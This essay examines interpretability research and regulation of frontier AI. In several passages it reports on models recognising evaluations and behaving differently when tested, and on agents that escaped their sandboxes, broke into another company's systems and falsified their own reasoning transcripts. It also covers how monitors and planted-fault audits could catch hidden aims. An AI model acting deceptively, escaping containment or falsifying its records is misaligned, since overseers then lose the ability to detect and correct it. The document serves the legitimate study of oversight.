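Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can write software, browse the web and send email. Their developers cannot foresee everything people will do with them, whereas a lender that trains a network on its own records knows what the network is for. People who demand explanations of frontier models want the developers themselves to understand a model well enough to rule out hidden faults, or hidden aims, before anyone relies on it.

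### Amodei's argument

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for this in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In outline:

1. Developers grow generative models through training and do not design them part by part, so they don't know in any detail why a model does what it does.
2. Training could therefore produce harmful tendencies that nobody intended, such as deceiving people or seeking power.
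3. Watching a model's behaviour cannot rule these out, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone is checking.
4. Tools that show what a model is computing could reveal such tendencies, as an MRI scan reveals disease.
5. AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, perhaps before these tools work.
6. It would be "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.
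7. Companies, researchers and governments should therefore speed up interpretability research and try to buy time for it.

Even Salvaggio, who dislikes the way companies talk about black boxes, accepts that developers lack this knowledge. The claim about watching behaviour is more contentious, but the evidence for it has grown. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a tool that translates the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude into text. The tool indicated that Claude took 26% of a standard set of programming problems for a test, compared with under 1% of conversations with real users who had agreed to share their data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes an experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misalignment score in a safety evaluation rose from 0% to 8% after researchers subtracted the internal pattern associated with being tested. Such an edit can itself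 cause bad behaviour, so the 8% cannot be read as the true rate, but it does cast doubt on the 0%. London's defence of opaque medicine relied on trials, in which a drug cannot detect that it is being tested.

In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking outside somewhat artificial experiments. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) calls this a conspiracy lasting several days and lists similar incidents involving agents from Anthropic and Google.

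Amodei did not conclude that developers must understand a model before anyone uses it. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and asked other companies and universities to put more people on the work. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. But he opposed mandating the tests themselves, because the practice was so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require.

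Amodei also wanted export controls on advanced chips, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two over China. They could then "spend" part of that lead on getting interpretability ready. This is the weakest part of the plan because it means slowing down, and in a footnote he compares slowing AI companies in a free market to stopping a freight train with a toe. His timeline is also a problem, since he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035, well after he expected powerful systems to arrive.

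### From features to circuits

Amodei has in mind mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. Researchers study the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes a text. They first hoped that each neuron would represent one idea. In image models some did, such as a car detector that responded when wheel detectors in an earlier layer were active. In language models, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated things.

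The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three facts about a borrower:

- a recent default: (1, 0)
- a new job: (−0.5, 0.87)
- a rented home: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the text mentions only a new job, the two neurons take the values (−0.5, 0.87), and anyone who knows the three patterns can identify the fact. Someone who watches only the first neuron learns little, because it reacts to all three facts. The scheme works because most concepts are absent from most texts. If all three facts were present at equal strength, the patterns would cancel and both neurons would be at zero.

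Nobody gives researchers the list of patterns, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find one. It rewrites each set of activations a as a sum of patterns d, called features, each multiplied by a strength f:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training makes the following total as small as possible:

(squared difference between a and the sum) + λ × (total of the strengths)

The second term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, which pushes it towards using a few that each mean something. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million are at most about 3% of the total.

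A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them, so researchers also trace circuits, the chains by which some features activate others. In a well-known example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. To trace the answer, they replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of 30 million features, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route also led from Dallas to Austin.

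The researchers then tested the account by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible explanation given afterwards, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have predicted the wrong result.

The researchers could explain how the model handled one sentence about Dallas, but they were far from explaining the model as a whole. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a fraction of what the model computed. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. In a smaller model they used to develop the method, the readable substitute chose the same next word as the original only about half the time.

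### Whether there are mechanisms to find

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this gap will not close. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A frontier model is a complex system, with vast numbers of parts that affect one another weakly.
2. Scientists understand such systems through their large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule.
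3. A model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must omit nearly everything.
4. The omissions will include unusual cases, where risks often arise.
5. More than a decade of research has produced exciting findings but none that lasted.
6. Funders and companies should therefore move resources away from mechanisms.

They cite several failures to support the claim about the research record. In one study, researchers set some of a network's layers to random values, and the images meant to show which parts of a picture the network relied on barely changed. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind needed months to find the neurons behind one task in a model with 70 billion weights, and its account held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly.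 DeepMind later used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, and the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline.

The argument about length is sound if the goal is a complete explanation, but an inspector may need to answer only one question, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested. A doctor can find a tumour without an account of every cell. Hendrycks and Hiscott more or less agree, since they would keep looking inside models, only at a higher level. They recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. They disagree with Amodei about how finely to analyse the model, and suggest that his MRI comparison fits their approach better than his.

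In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, denies that networks are so tangled. Cammarata returned to an old image model whose last layer had helped convince the field of superposition, because hardly any of its neurons made sense. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

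If that is right, it removes one obstacle. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related results from Goodfire on language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single recognisable role. But testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their models, whose designs are secret. Knowing what each neuron usually does is also different from knowing what billions of connections do together. And researchers label a neuron by observing its activity on texts they have chosen, which is how they went wrong with BERT.

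### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, is a less hostile critic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, written in a personal capacity, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research will yield highly reliable ways to check a superintelligent system, "with interpretability or otherwise". Nanda thinks people came to see interpretability as the one true path because tests of behaviour have obvious flaws, and did not hold interpretability to the same standard. Signs of deception inside a model are important evidence, but a researcher who finds none may have looked in the wrong place or used tools that miss the relevant part of the computation.

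Nanda would therefore use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose tests before release miss 20% of hidden faults, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning misses 30%, and a tool that reads its activations misses 40%. If they fail independently, only 2.4% of faults escape all three. If every fault that escapes the tests also escapes the other two, 20% get through and the other two add nothing. A model that has learned to look well behaved might defeat both the tests and the monitor. Activations are a different kind of evidence, so even a mediocre tool for reading them could be worth having.

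One simple tool is the probe, a small weighted sum like the lender's model with three weights, but with activations as its inputs. Researchers train it to detect one thing, such as dishonesty, using examples of honest and dishonest answers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Nanda's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries simple methods such as prompting and probes before more complicated ones. This guards against findings that look impressive but turn out to be useless. But a team can get better at the stand-in task without getting better at the real problem,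 and *Balancing Rigor and Utility* criticizes the plan for not explaining how anyone would notice. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected more broadly that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before the theories existed.

The Hugging Face break-in supports Nanda's emphasis on having several defences, including dull ones. In *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the blogger James Henry quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Outside investigators later worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and the investigators found successful small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of those they evaluated. By Henry's account,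 neither OpenAI's report nor the investigators' mentions anyone examining the model's activations. Better interpretability might have helped the investigators, but OpenAI could have caught the break-in with a tool it already had.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, the company most committed to full understanding, changed course too. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), the researcher Jack Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks completely by splitting them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. He explained that over the past year the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months.

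One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning was already an incomplete guide to what produced an answer. If it becomes less reliable, developers will depend more on reading activations. Lindsey's other reason is that companies have misbehaviour to investigate, including cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what a model was computing when it acted.

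The team concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. It has had more success translating activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. The 26% figure for Claude's suspicion of tests came from this tool. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as a remedy for older tools whose outputs did not "speak for themselves". However, a description could help the second model rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader.

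Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on deployed models on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team is also continuing some basic research on how models represent the world and how they apply what they learn in training to new situations.

This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about complete explanations, at least for now. But it counts against their verdict that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent", because a company is using the results. The deadline for Amodei's target of reliably detecting most problems is a year away, but tools that cannot yet serve as the main defence are still some way from meeting it.

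### What the rules for frontier developers demand

Four sets of rules apply to frontier developers in Europe and the United States, and two of them are voluntary:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Assess severe risks, test models, usually involve outside evaluators, report to the EU's AI Office |
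| Senate Bill 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |

None of them requires a developer to understand how its model works. The EU code probably comes closest. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties on the most capable models. A company that signs its safety chapter must justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, and state what would undermine that justification. The company must consider the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so the code covers a tendency to deceive. But it can do all of this with tests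 of behaviour. The code mentions techniques for making a model's written reasoning transparent, but only as an example of an emerging safeguard.

California's law mostly requires disclosure, the kind of rule Amodei asked for. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also report any case in which a model deceives them to escape their controls in a way that materially raises such a risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't require companies to use interpretability or report on it specifically, so a developer that never looks inside its models can comply. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made New York's law resemble California's, but with a shorter deadline for reporting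 incidents and a new oversight office.

The White House accord relies on audits. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An audit of controls can establish that a company ran the tests it promised to run, which would have been useful at OpenAI in July, but not that anyone knows why the model passed them.

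### What an understanding requirement could measure

No developer can fully explain a frontier model, so a law requiring full explanation would ban all of them, including the ones people already use to draft letters. A workable law would have to set a lower standard, and inspectors would need a way to measure whether a model met it.

Regulators could measure how much of a model its developer has explained, for instance by counting the features identified or checking how often a readable substitute gives the same output as the model. These figures are easy to compare, but a developer could explain 95% of a model's computation and leave out the 5% that matters, as Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual cases suggests. Companies would also have a reason to explain whatever was easiest.

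A better measure is whether the developer's methods find faults that someone else has planted. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had one group of researchers train a model to pursue a hidden aim, and four teams who did not know the aim investigate it. Three teams found it. The fourth could only question the model, without access to its weights or training data. But the successful teams also searched the training data, so the result does not show how much interpretability contributed.

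A regulator could turn the exercise into a standard test. Suppose an independent body plants 60 different faults in copies of a model and the developer's methods find all 60. If the methods missed 5% of such faults, their chance of finding all 60 would be about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰). The body would also need to include clean copies, because a method that flagged every copy would get a perfect score too. Even with clean copies included, a perfect score would show only that the developer can find faults like the planted ones. A fault that arose on its own during training might be harder to detect, and nobody knows how much harder.

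The planted faults would also have to stay secret. Amodei warns developers against training a model on what interpretability tools reveal, because the model could learn to pass their checks while keeping the fault. He would treat the tools as a hidden test and use them sparingly during training.

A more modest rule would require developers to report whether each new model is harder to monitor than the last and, if it is, to justify the change. OpenAI has already published such a comparison for GPT-6 Astra. The rule would fit O'Keefe and Winter's argument that more capable AI must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A numerical limit would be premature because, according to the primer, many monitoring techniques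 are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Either rule could depend on what the model is allowed to do. If a model only suggests wording for emails, a person can check each suggestion, and a good record in ordinary use may be enough. An agent that can run code on a hospital's servers for days may do damage before anyone has read its output, and if it behaves differently when tested, its record is poor evidence of safety. The case for requiring developers to examine a model's internal workings is strongest for agents like that.

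### Who would gain and who would lose

Anthropic would probably gain from a strict requirement. It has invested heavily in interpretability, and Amodei wrote that it would try to use this work to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations. This interest is a reason not to let any one company choose the test, though it does not make his argument wrong. Firms that sell interpretability tools would also gain. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. If the largest developers bought the few firms with this expertise, regulators would have trouble finding independent inspectors.

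Smaller developers would lose most if the law required each of them to maintain its own research team, though outsiders could do part of the work for those that publish their weights. Only the owner of a closed model can study its activations unless it lets inspectors in, and companies will object that inspections put their weights and trade secrets at risk. Developers who have found it safer not to investigate their own systems would no longer have that option.

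Inspections would benefit the public if they caught a dangerous model and harm it if they needlessly delayed useful ones. How often either happens would depend partly on whether anyone acts on the findings. Amodei expects that interpretability could supply the "smoking gun" that convinces people of the danger. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is somewhat sceptical that evidence from inside a model would persuade people it was deceptive if they had not seen it misbehave. A regulator who wanted to block a release based on a probe's results would have to defend that decision against the company's own experts.

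A loan applicant would gain very little directly from a requirement that frontier models be understood before they are used. If the lender used such a model to assess applications, the developer might have shown that it had no hidden aims and still be unable to explain why the model turned her down.
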